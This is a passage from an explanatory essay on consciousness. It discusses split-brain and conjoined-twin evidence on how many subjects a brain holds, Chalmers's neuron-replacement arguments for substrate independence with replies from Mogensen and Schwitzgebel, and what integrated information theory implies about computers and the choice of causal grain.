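BT did well on every task. The other three did well only when one hemisphere could do the whole task. TJ's results for touch are the clearest, because she was always right within one hand and did no better than chance between hands. Many of the other results come from too few trials to mean much. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as chance, although guessing would get only one right on average.

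Bekir and colleagues see these results as evidence against Pinto's conclusion. But they tested the three patients between 6 and 34 months after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had lived with separated hemispheres for many years. Over that time, Pinto's patients might have learned to cue better, or their hemispheres might have developed new ways to work as one.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, looked for the same pattern in brain activity. They scanned six patients at rest and compared them with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. In the four patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated than usual. Coordination looked nearly normal in BT, who had about 10% of his corpus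 callosum left, and in another patient, who had about 62%. If a healthy corpus callosum has 200 million evenly spread fibres, BT has around 20 million left.

Researchers first tested BT almost six years after his operation, so nobody knows whether his hemispheres worked together from the start or recovered later. Miller suspects that BT's brain found new routes through the remaining fibres. This is consistent with some earlier patients with similar cuts, who still had trouble with certain tasks within months of surgery. But *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports scans of 22 patients before and after surgery, with no recovery in the few followed for several years.

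Coordinated activity also doesn't prove that two hemispheres are communicating. In a later study, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched 15 minutes of film (*Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, 2026). The film made activity in the two hemispheres more similar, presumably because both received the same sights and sounds. Shared input probably doesn't explain BT's normal scan, since he was at rest and patients with complete cuts had very different scans under the same conditions.

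### Whether one mind splits suddenly

In another abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argues that these patients support his and Tononi's prediction from IIT that gradually weakening the corpus callosum would suddenly split one mind into two. He thinks that BT has not crossed the threshold for this split and that patients with complete cuts have.

BT seems a difficult case for IIT, because the theory scores a system by its weakest cut, and a centimetre of fibres looks like a weak connection between two hemispheres. Koch answers that the remaining fibres are in the right place. IIT's supporters think everyday experience depends on the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids, so the fibres at the back may matter most.

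This is possible, but nobody has calculated integrated information for BT's brain or either hemisphere, so IIT's supporters can't say how many fibres are enough. If BT had behaved like the other patients, they could have said that he had too few fibres left, and that result would have supported the theory equally well.

The evidence that the change is sudden is also weak. Santander's patients had about 0%, 10% or 62% of the corpus callosum left, so a change somewhere below 10% could have been either abrupt or gradual. Bekir and colleagues mention an earlier patient, JKN, who may have had a smaller remnant than BT and had trouble with only some tasks. Other reports suggest that a few fibres at the back can carry visual information but little else. Under IIT, each of these patients is either one subject or two, but their behaviour is somewhere in between.

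A threshold would also be compatible with theories other than IIT. Signals in BT's brain may take longer routes through the remaining connections between the hemispheres. A supporter of global workspace theory could say that information still reaches the whole brain as long as some route exists. To support the exclusion rule in particular, researchers would need evidence that the number of subjects changes suddenly, beyond any change in how well the hemispheres communicate.

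### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Susan Dominus's 2011 New York Times article *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head. Brain images show what looks like a thin line of tissue between the two brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most signals from the senses, and the girls' doctors thought it entirely possible that what one girl senses reaches her sister's brain.

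The evidence that the twins share sensations comes mostly from these images and from what people around them have noticed. Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) noted that nobody had formally tested whether conjoined twins share perceptions, and warned that the special abilities parents describe often disappear in formal tests. Careful tests could show that Krista responds to things that only Tatiana sees or feels, but they would not show whether the girls share one experience or have two similar ones. The same difficulty arises with Ann and Ben's toothache.

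The philosopher Tom Cochrane (not the surgeon) accepts that practical tests can't show directly whether the twins share experiences. But in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), he argues that they most likely do, because of where the brain processes an experience's content. Roughly, he reasons that if the processing that makes something a feeling of touch happens in one place, and both girls have access to the result, then there is one feeling and both of them have it.

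The argument depends on where the signal crosses between the brains. If Tatiana's brain finishes processing the touch before the result reaches Krista, a shared experience is plausible. But the thalamus is a relay, and a signal that crosses there might continue to each girl's own cortex. Both brains would then process it, and there would probably be two experiences.

In principle, doctors could learn more by briefly suppressing the area of Krista's cortex that processes touch. If she stopped feeling touches on Tatiana's skin while Tatiana still felt them, Krista may have been having her own copies of Tatiana's feelings, or she may have lost access to Tatiana's. If the doctors instead suppressed the same area in Tatiana's brain and both girls stopped feeling the touches, there may have been only one feeling, or Tatiana's feeling may have been causing Krista's.

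IIT implies that the twins have separate copies of the experience. Each brain is presumably far more integrated than the two together, so under IIT there are two conscious systems, which can't overlap. If the twins share a single experience, both the exclusion rule and Mørch's argument that subjects can't share experiences are wrong. The twins would therefore be a better test of these claims than split-brain patients, if anyone could find out whether they share one experience or have separate copies.

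### Why behaviour doesn't settle the number

A patient's own reports can also be wrong. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it. She also couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said that something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she copied most of the patterns easily. Her explanation was sincere but apparently false, because the part of her brain that spoke had no access to the real cause. This fits Blackmon's point that introspection can't rule out a second subject.

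Normal behaviour doesn't settle the question either. BT behaves like someone with an intact corpus callosum, but this shows that he is a single subject only if people with intact brains are single subjects too. If each hemisphere could be conscious alone, and a system can be conscious without scoring higher than the systems it overlaps with, then a healthy brain might contain at least three subjects, the two hemispheres and the whole. They would produce the same behaviour as a single subject, because the same neurons would move the muscles.

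Researchers could test theories on easier questions, such as when people lose consciousness, and then use the most successful one to count subjects. Such tests might slightly favour IIT's exclusion rule, since IIT has more trouble explaining dreamless sleep without it. But they can't settle whether, under global workspace theory, every workspace in a brain is conscious or only the largest, because both views lead to the same predictions about when someone is awake, asleep or under anaesthetic.

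## Replacing a brain part by part: the argument for substrate independence

A silicon copy of your brain that behaved exactly as you do would say it was conscious whether or not it was. We couldn't find out by asking it, so supporters of substrate independence rely on an argument instead.

### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. If two systems have the same causal graph and are in corresponding states, they have the same experience.
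2. Materials other than living tissue could realise the causal graph of a conscious brain.

The conclusion is that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. By premise 2, something made of another material could have the same causal graph as any given conscious brain. By premise 1, it would then have the same experience as that brain.

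The argument depends mainly on premise 1, causal-graph invariance. People who think consciousness requires neurons believe that two systems could match in all these causal relations and still differ in experience, which contradicts premise 1. Premise 2 only ensures that premise 1 applies to something besides brains.

A criterion for consciousness that doesn't mention material isn't enough to establish substrate independence. Global workspace theory's criterion concerns broadcasting and doesn't mention neurons, so a machine with a workspace would meet it, but this doesn't show that the criterion is true. A shopper might pick out diamonds by looking for clear stones that sparkle. Cubic zirconia fits that description and contains no carbon, but a diamond still has to be made of carbon. Similarly, someone with a biological theory of consciousness can agree that every conscious brain has a workspace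 and add that the workspace has to consist of neurons.

Chalmers therefore tries to support premise 1 without assuming any particular criterion. Appeals to intuition had led to a stand-off. Block found it absurd that a nation organised like a brain could feel anything, and John Searle thought the same about water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to produce consciousness, yet they do. He hopes to break the stand-off by imagining surgeons who gradually replace a brain.

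### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose that premise 1 is false because silicon can't support experience. Dave is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Robot has the same functional organisation as Dave but consists of chips and feels nothing. Chalmers describes a series of operations that leads from one to the other:

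1. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip, and convert its results back.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, so the devices between them are no longer necessary.
3. They continue until no neurons are left, and the result is a copy of Robot.

The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so everyone in the series behaves as Dave would. But Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so experience must either vanish at a single step along the series or fade over many.

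If the experiences vanish at a single step, replacing one neuron makes the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. Chalmers thinks any such point would be arbitrary. Surgeons could also replace that neuron bit by bit, until replacing just a few molecules ended the experience. He knows of no fundamental law under which one quantity jumps when another changes smoothly. He adds that someone could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Mogensen finds the blinking less strange, because some researchers think ordinary experience consists of separate frames, with gaps that nobody would notice because nobody is conscious during them.

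If the experiences fade, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink instead of bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and has only the mildest twinge of a headache. Yet Joe praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers considers this very implausible, and concludes that Joe's experiences are probably as vivid as Dave's and that Robot is conscious too. This is called the fading qualia argument, because "qualia" is the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience.

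Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know the truth but be unable to say it. He would try to shout that he was going blind, and hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's brain could correspond to this horrified belief that he is going blind. Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and presumably the belief isn't in the chips either.

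People do sometimes make huge mistakes about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients aren't reasoning normally, whereas Joe's mind works as well as Dave's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that if Joe's introspection misses nearly everything, it is working badly. Insisting that it works well because it has the same functional organisation as Dave's would assume that organisation is what matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen agrees with Block on this, but suspects that somebody could repair Chalmers's argument, because something about Joe is clearly bizarre.

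Chalmers also applies the argument to replacing neurons one by one with tiny people, so if it works at all, it supports the claim that Block's nation would be conscious. The tiny people could then take over one another's jobs until one person did everything and kept written records. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the argument, but they still have to explain what happens to Joe's experience during the replacement.

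### A switch between two circuits

The fading qualia argument is about whether a silicon duplicate has any experience at all. It doesn't rule out that the duplicate sees blue where Dave sees red, because the systems halfway between them wouldn't have to be wrong about how vivid their experiences were. Chalmers has another argument against this possibility.

Suppose a silicon duplicate of Dave sees blue where Dave sees red. The series between them contains people with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the brain replaced. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So somewhere in the series, two neighbours have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their brains differ in material.

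For simplicity, suppose the neighbours are Dave and Bill, and that Bill sees blue where Dave sees red. Surgeons copy Bill's silicon circuit and install the copy in Dave's head as a backup for the matching neurons, with a switch to choose which circuit affects the rest of his brain. While the neurons are in control, Dave sees a red apple. When someone flips the switch, his working brain is just like Bill's, so he sees a blue one. Flipping it back and forth would make his experience alternate between red and blue. But both circuits do the same job, so Dave never gasps, pauses or thinks that anything has changed.

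Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone could miss such a change while paying full attention. He adds that if material mattered, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing, since the molecules in our brains constantly change without affecting what our neurons do. The same switch also counts against the idea that silicon has no experience, because Dave's experience would then jump between vivid and faint without his noticing.

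Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. It doesn't rule out differences too small for Dave to notice, such as a slightly darker red. It also doesn't cover a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than Dave, because the two couldn't share circuits. The colours might change only at the edge of Dave's vision, where he isn't paying attention. And if the switch controlled half of the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers considers none of these gaps an attractive basis for rejecting the argument.

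Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find the result absurd. If the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after the switch, introspection might well miss a real change. A reader of his blog replied that Chalmers never claimed such a failure would be a contradiction. That is true, but it makes the argument depend on how reliable introspection is, and we have no experience of judging that in people with such a switch. The split-brain patient TJ was sincerely wrong about what she could feel, but surgery had changed her brain's organisation, so Chalmers could set her case aside.

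In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument. According to Mogensen, he has since decided that fading qualia is the stronger one.

Both arguments leave open the possibility of a silicon duplicate without experience. The fading argument shows that if such a duplicate is possible, then either a tiny replacement could extinguish a vivid experience or a rational person could be wrong about nearly all of his experiences. The dancing argument shows that, on the same assumption, someone could fail to notice a dramatic change in his own experience. Chalmers accepts that all of this is conceivable, and claims only that it is very unlikely under the actual laws of nature. He allows that someone might perform the switch experiment, but the subject would report no change whether or not his experience changed.

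### Where composition comes in

Both arguments assume that if each part keeps its role, the whole keeps its functional organisation. This assumption is safe because, if every chip responds to every possible series of signals as its neuron would have, the whole brain passes through corresponding states in the same order.

It doesn't follow that the whole keeps its integration. A chip's parts may affect one another very differently from the way a neuron's parts do. In the earlier toy example, where a system's score is the smallest number of cuts that divides it, four units all linked to one another score 3. We can replace each unit with a chip that plays the same role but contains five components, all linked to one another. One link still runs between each pair of chips.

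| System | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole, treated as 4 chips | 3 |
| The whole, treated as 20 components | 3 |
| Each chip, treated as 5 components | 4 |

Nothing has changed at the grain of the original units. But if only the highest of several overlapping scores counts, there are now four small conscious systems, and the whole isn't conscious. If the chips had been simpler inside, the whole could have remained the conscious system. Real neurons are complicated inside too, so nobody can say in advance whether a particular kind of chip would make the brain a better or worse candidate for consciousness than before.

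As the coarse-graining problem showed, IIT allows a silicon brain and an ordinary brain to have the same experience if they match at the grain where both score highest. Copying each neuron's effects on the others doesn't guarantee this match, because the inside of a chip can affect which grain and which system score highest. So under IIT, replacing neurons one by one with chips preserves experience only if the chips have the right inner structure.

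Albantakis and colleagues use a simpler example to separate experience from behaviour. Their three small systems respond identically to every input and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. Two of them each form a complex of three units with a φs of 2. To describe the structure of an experience, IIT uses a further quantity, Φ, which adds up the causal contributions of a complex's subsets and the relations among them. One of the two has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64, so under IIT their experiences are very different. The units of these systems affect one another in different ways, so the example does not contradict Chalmers's principle. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that it is a matter of interpretation whether other neuroscientific theories also require a particular causal implementation.

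*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) applies the replacement story to IIT. In one version, tiny devices send a neuron's inputs to a computer outside the head, which calculates what the neuron would have done and sends back the result. Tononi and Koch deny that simulating a brain on an ordinary computer is enough for consciousness, and the paper infers that they are committed to gradual fading. But under the exclusion rule, the conscious system would probably shrink as neurons dropped out of it, until some smaller system scored higher and the person's consciousness ended suddenly. In that case, IIT's supporters would have to accept both that Joe is badly wrong about his experience and that replacing one final neuron ends his consciousness. They already accept sudden changes when brains are joined, so Chalmers's complaint about arbitrary jumps applies to the exclusion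 rule in general.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) concludes that IIT can neither avoid fading and dancing qualia nor accept them without major revision. This seems too strong, because IIT's supporters distinguish what a system is from what it does, and noticing a change and reporting it are things a brain does. They can say that in unusual brains, what is noticed and reported doesn't match what is experienced. But this answer worsens the problem that Blackmon's duplicates raised for IIT. If Joe supported the theory, he would go on finding its axioms self-evident even when he had hardly any experience left.

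### If it is vague what counts as a brain

Mogensen replies to the fading qualia argument in a paper that *Synthese* published in November 2025. He wants to show that someone with a biological theory of consciousness can describe what happens between Dave and Robot without accepting either of Chalmers's options. His reply depends on two assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it is holistic.

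He starts from the view that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue. Water has to be H₂O, so a different clear, drinkable liquid isn't water. Likewise, on this view, the same pattern in silicon isn't an experience. Evidence suggests that human experience involves a coordinated pattern spread across much of the brain. Replacing neurons with chips keeps this pattern the same but makes it less and less clear that the pattern is brain activity, because there is no exact proportion of neurons that a brain must have.

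Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers slowly replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but it is always clear that there is no bronze of Plato there.

Joe's experience is supposed to be like the statue. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, so he doesn't see tepid pink or hear a distant rumble. If vague statements can be neither true nor false, it is also not true of any particular neuron that Dave's experience was present before surgeons replaced that neuron and absent afterwards. So the experience neither fades nor suddenly disappears.

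Joe still says that he is conscious, though this is not definitely true. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because Chalmers's principle is that conscious people can generally judge their own experiences correctly, and no one in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about their experiences. Robot also says that it is conscious, and both sides have accepted for the sake of argument that this is definitely false.

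Chalmers and others find it hard to believe that it could be indeterminate whether someone is conscious at all. Mogensen answers that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by tiny steps, so a sharp line between the first conscious creature and its parents would be very hard to believe. He also thinks insisting on a sharp line almost begs the question. Brain activity obviously has vague boundaries, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect consciousness to have them too.

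### A sentence in fading pencil

Some philosophers deny that vague statements can lack a truth value. They think there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, although nobody can find out what it is. On this view, Dave's experience stops at an exact neuron. Even philosophers who accept that vague statements can lack a truth value may have to say that the experience stops at some neuron, though it isn't true of any particular neuron that the experience stops there.

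Mogensen argues that a sudden end isn't so absurd. Suppose he writes a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow up to the last legible sentence, after which there is no description at all.

An experience also represents things, such as a yellow uniform. It may keep representing the uniform as just as bright while the brain activity behind it becomes a poorer example of brain activity. We usually learn about our experiences by attending to what they represent, so Joe would have nothing to notice, because the uniforms would look as bright to him as they do to Dave until his experience ended.

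The analogy makes a sudden end easier to understand, but the dispute is about whether Joe's experience is like handwriting. A skeptic could say that the brightness of an experience belongs to the experience itself, as the darkness of the pencil marks belongs to the writing.

Mogensen prefers his analogy to a mathematical defence of sudden disappearance that Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez published in 2024. They suppose that H, the vividness of an experience, changes over time according to the equation

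dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. When L is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the level at which it settles drops to about 0.71. Below −0.25, no positive level is stable, and vividness falls to zero. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid.

Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation. Even if it did, H would fall through every value between 0.71 and zero, so there would be a period of faint experience. How long it lasted would depend on further assumptions.

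### Replacing the visual neurons first

The argument so far does not depend on which neurons the surgeons replace first. Suppose they start with all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. If experience requires brain tissue, it seems that Joe should now hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would still describe the uniforms, and Chalmers's objection would again apply in full.

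Mogensen needs holism to avoid this. According to neural holism, the activity that carries sounds or pains is conscious only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that brings together information from many areas. Joe's hearing therefore can't remain definitely conscious while his sight disappears. The overall pattern includes visual information that the chips now carry, and if it is unclear whether this pattern counts as brain activity, it is unclear whether Joe has any experience.

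Holism can allow that someone with a damaged visual cortex still hears and feels, because that person's overall pattern consists of brain tissue and only lacks visual information. Joe's case is different because chips still supply the visual information.

Mogensen supports neural holism with a claim about experience: each part of a person's experience is conscious only because the whole is. This would explain why a person's experiences at any moment are unified. The claim is weaker than Basile's holism, discussed earlier, because on this view the same pain can continue while the rest of the person's experience changes. Chalmers accepts holism about experience, with some caveats, so he can't easily reject this part of the reply.

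Philosophers who reject holism can accept, for example, recurrent processing theory, which says that activity in a small area at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. But such activity might not be available for introspection, so a person could have experiences that she can't report. That would cast doubt on Chalmers's principle about accurate judgement for a different reason. Mogensen concludes that the fading qualia argument is difficult to use whether or not one accepts holism, although he allows that there may be a way to solve the problem.

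In the 2024 working paper, Mogensen said the greatest weakness of his reply was that it needed holism. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but went "back and forth" on whether holism was believable. He doesn't repeat these remarks in the published version, but he still treats holism as more open to challenge than vagueness, because an opponent can reject it without begging the question.

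Holism also has an odd consequence when brains are joined. Suppose surgeons join Ben's brain to a silicon brain so closely that a single pattern of activity spans both. Ben's brain was definitely conscious before, and the surgeons changed nothing inside it. But half of the new pattern is in silicon, so it seems indeterminate whether Ben's brain activity is still conscious. A defender could say that the pattern within Ben's brain is rich enough to count separately. But then it is hard to see why the pattern in the rest of Joe's brain shouldn't also count separately when chips handle his vision.

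### Objections on the forum

When Mogensen's working paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2024, commenters mostly defended functionalism and didn't directly attack his assumptions about vagueness and holism.

David Mathers argued that there is no good alternative to functionalism. If consciousness is neurobiological, we know before meeting any aliens that those without neurons aren't conscious. He found this wild, since we would surely want to see how they behaved and what went on inside them first. Mogensen's published paper partly answers this, because it makes the same reply available to theories that require living tissue of any kind, and these theories allow that aliens with a different biology could be conscious. But Mathers thought it unclear how to draw a principled line that includes strange aliens and excludes robots.

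The commenter MichaelStJules argued that if Dave is conscious and his silicon copy isn't, it seems to be luck that Dave's beliefs about his experiences are true, since the copy forms the same beliefs through matching processes. A biological theorist can answer that conscious brain activity causes Dave's beliefs, just as smoke sets off a smoke alarm during a fire even if steam can also set it off. However, someone who hears only the alarm can't tell whether smoke or steam caused it, and Dave likewise couldn't tell by introspection that he was the conscious one.

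MichaelStJules also suggested that some substrate independence is hard to deny. Human brains vary and are full of random noise, so the exact details can't all matter, and it doesn't seem essential that neurons contain carbon. He was inclined to think that artificial neurons could preserve consciousness, depending on what they were like.

### Whether a chip can do a neuron's job

The dispute over Joe assumes that surgeons could make the chips. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts this, drawing on the philosopher Rosa Cao. Perhaps only another neuron could do everything a neuron does. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and its membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide spreads from cell to cell straight through their membranes. Blood flow and supporting cells also affect what neurons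 do, and many changes build up inside a neuron long before they affect its firing.

These facts cast doubt on premise 2, not premise 1. Chalmers's principle could still be true, as Mogensen pointed out, but without premise 2 it would not establish substrate independence. The facts about nitric oxide also make it harder to treat a neuron as a separate part with a definite list of inputs and outputs, which the surgeons have to do before they can replace it.

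Neurons are noisy, so Chalmers has argued that an imperfect chip is good enough if its output falls within the range the original might have produced. Peter Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change whenever they are active, and never respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice. Small differences would therefore build up over time, even if each response was within the normal range. MichaelStJules thinks this needn't matter if the brain always ends up in a state an ordinary brain could plausibly have reached. That would preserve a mind much like Dave's, but not the exact match that premise 1 requires.

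Schwitzgebel also has an objection that would apply even if the chips were perfect. The replacement guarantees that Joe and Robot will say they are conscious, whatever they experience, so their saying it is no evidence that they are. Chalmers designed his argument to avoid this problem by relying on the general accuracy of conscious people rather than on Robot's word. But Schwitzgebel thinks that gradual replacement may be a situation where introspection fails. If he is right, we can infer little about Joe from the accuracy of ordinary people.

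Some other biological theories hold that only a system that continually makes and maintains itself can be conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a robot could meet a minimal version of this condition by repairing its shell, replacing its processors and building near-copies of itself, although it wouldn't renew its parts chemically as living cells do. He thinks a biological case against conscious machines must identify a feature that consciousness requires and no machine could have, and that nobody has yet done so convincingly.

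He thinks an argument that doesn't involve replacing anything gives better support for a modest kind of substrate independence. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so other complex species probably exist somewhere. It would be a suspicious coincidence if only creatures on Earth were conscious. Some conscious species presumably have bodies very unlike ours, perhaps with hydraulics in place of nerves, so consciousness probably doesn't require the fine details of human neurons.

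This argument avoids premise 1, since the aliens needn't share our causal graph. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument would. Evolution might always produce some feature that silicon chips lack, in which case consciousness could occur in many kinds of living thing and still depend on what they are made of.

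## Which causal graph: grain, boundaries and computers

According to causal-graph invariance, two systems with the same causal graph have the same experience. But a physical object has more than one causal graph, depending on the size of the units, the length of the time steps and how much of the surroundings a researcher includes. Two systems can therefore have the same graph under one set of choices and different graphs under another.

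### One object with several graphs

Three lamps, A, B and C, stand in a ring. Every second, B copies A's state from one second earlier, C copies B's, and A copies C's. If someone sets each lamp in turn and checks the others one second later, her causal graph will have arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C to A.

Now suppose she checks only every two seconds. By then A's state has passed through B to C, so she finds arrows from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, and the ring seems to run the other way. If she checks every three seconds, each state has returned to where it started, and she finds that each lamp affects only itself.

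Each graph is accurate for its own time step. But three separate lamps that always stay as they are have the same graph as the ring at three-second steps and a different graph from the ring at one-second steps. Someone who believes in causal-graph invariance has to say which comparison matters for experience.

Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, but many grains usually meet this requirement. A finer grain makes the principle less likely to be false, because fewer pairs of systems match. At the finest grain the principle is nearly trivial, because only an atom-for-atom copy of a brain, made of the same material, would match the brain. Substrate independence therefore needs a grain that is fine enough to determine experience and coarse enough for silicon to match. The replacement arguments start from the premise that the chips copy neurons,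 so they don't establish that the grain of neurons meets both conditions, although many people assume it does.

### How IIT chooses a grain

Under IIT, the correct grain for a system is the one that gives it the highest φs. Albantakis and colleagues list candidate units for the brain, from whole regions to neurons, molecules and quarks, with time steps from minutes to microseconds. Barrett and colleagues add that someone has to choose what counts as a unit's state. For a group of neurons, the state could be whether any of them fired or how many times they fired.

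*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a coarse unit must meet. A coarse unit consists of finer units, a number of fine time steps, and a rule that translates what the finer units do over those steps into one of two states. It can have only two states because a third would let causal power from the fine level count at the coarse level, where no cut could affect it. Coarse units can't share parts. Each must have a higher φs than anything inside it, but its φs doesn't have to be higher than that of the larger systems that contain it. One system can include units of different grains.

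In *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) and in later work, some simulated systems have more causal power at a coarser grain than at the finest one, even though a coarse description leaves things out. Noise is one reason. Suppose that each of three units goes into the right state 80% of the time, independently of the others. If we treat them as one unit that is ON when most of them are ON, that unit is right about 90% of the time. But replacing three units with one also takes away some causal power, so the coarser grain has more overall only when the gain in reliability outweighs that loss.

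Coarse units can also be formed without averaging. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* treats a model neuron as a closed box that takes in spikes and either produces a spike or doesn't. Averaging the states of its synapses, cell body and axon would mean little, because these parts do different jobs.

Barrett and colleagues argue that the rule, though precise, often can't be applied. IIT needs a table of how likely each next state is, given the present one. Suppose someone records only lamp B in the ring, once a second. B's present state doesn't help her predict its next one, which depends on B's state two seconds ago. At this grain, the system has a memory that the table leaves out. Barrett and colleagues point out that brains have such memory at the grains researchers normally use, so IIT's calculation gives no result for them. One possible repair is to treat all past histories as equally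 likely, but the result doesn't always converge as the calculation includes earlier states.

*Intrinsic units* starts from the finest units, assumes their table is complete, and builds coarser units from them. If physics provides such units, this approach may remove the difficulty in principle. But nobody has the table for a brain, so we can't yet use IIT to determine whether neurons are the right units for comparing a brain with anything else.

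### A computer that simulates four units

The choice of grain matters most for computers. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system with a computer that simulates it perfectly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison in detail.

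The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another directly. The computer has 117 units and the basic layout of an ordinary computer. Four registers (small stores of data) hold the current states of the simulated units, and other registers hold a program that encodes the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a switch that selects among stored values, uses the current states to look up the next ones. Buffers then hold the results until a clock lets the four registers change.

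| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | high for its size | 6 or less |

Φ is IIT's measure of how much experience a complex has. Under IIT, the target is one conscious system, while the computer is 24 separate and much simpler ones, even though it simulates the target's sequence of states.

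The researchers then gave the computer a different target, four units that follow Rule 110. The new target's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple. We should expect this from a machine whose program can change while its wiring stays the same. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) makes a similar point by comparing a mechanical device built to compute integrals with a computer that calculates them using the same few primitive mechanisms it uses for any other task.

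Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating her neurons, without reproducing her experience. Their calculation covers only a tiny machine. Extending it to large ones depends on the plausible claim that a computer of the design they studied still sends its signals through a few narrow channels however big it gets.

### Whether the computer has the target's graph

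Someone who looks only at the four registers, and only once every eight updates, can set the register for P, wait, and find that the others have changed exactly as Q, R and S would have. At this grain, the computer seems to have the same causal graph as the target and to meet Chalmers's definition of the same functional organisation. Causal-graph invariance would then imply that if the target is conscious, the computer has the same experience.

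IIT's supporters answer that this grain isn't available. The computer's parts would have to form four coarse units, each integrated and sharing nothing with the others, but all four registers depend on the same program, multiplexer and clock. Marshall and colleagues report that coarser grains don't help, partly because of these bottlenecks and partly because the computer's natural units don't match the units it simulates.

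A defender of Chalmers could say that the other 113 units are just the machinery that lets one register affect another, like the chemistry at a synapse. The comparison is imperfect, because each synapse has its own chemistry, while every simulated influence passes through one multiplexer. But it isn't clear why sharing this machinery should matter to experience unless IIT is already right about integration. The study therefore shows what IIT implies about computers, but gives someone who doubts IIT little reason to accept those implications.

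The result also depends on the version of IIT. Under the revised definition from Mayner and colleagues, a system whose next state is certain has a φs of zero. If the target's units are fully deterministic, like ordinary logic gates, the target would therefore be no more conscious than the computer at this grain. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both systems and to test machines with other designs. Neuromorphic computers, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, have many channels working in parallel and might form larger complexes.

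IIT's objection is therefore to the layout of ordinary computers, not to silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Under IIT, a version of causal-graph invariance holds, but running the right program is not enough to produce the right graph.

### How much of the surroundings to include

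Even if everyone agreed on a grain, they would still have to decide where the graph ends. Under IIT, Blackmon's duplicates differ in consciousness although they match internally, and a system's φs also depends on the states of its neighbours. So if "the same causal graph" refers only to the links inside a system, IIT contradicts causal-graph invariance.

The obvious repair is to include the surroundings. Under IIT, two systems have the same experience if they have the same internal graph, the same links to everything else, and surroundings with the same graph and in the same state. *Intrinsic units* strongly supports this version by claiming that the table of transitions for the finest units in the universe is the physical world, not just a description of it, and that mass, charge and spin are nothing further. If that is right, two universes with the same complete graph can't differ in material,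 because there is nothing beyond the graph for them to differ in.

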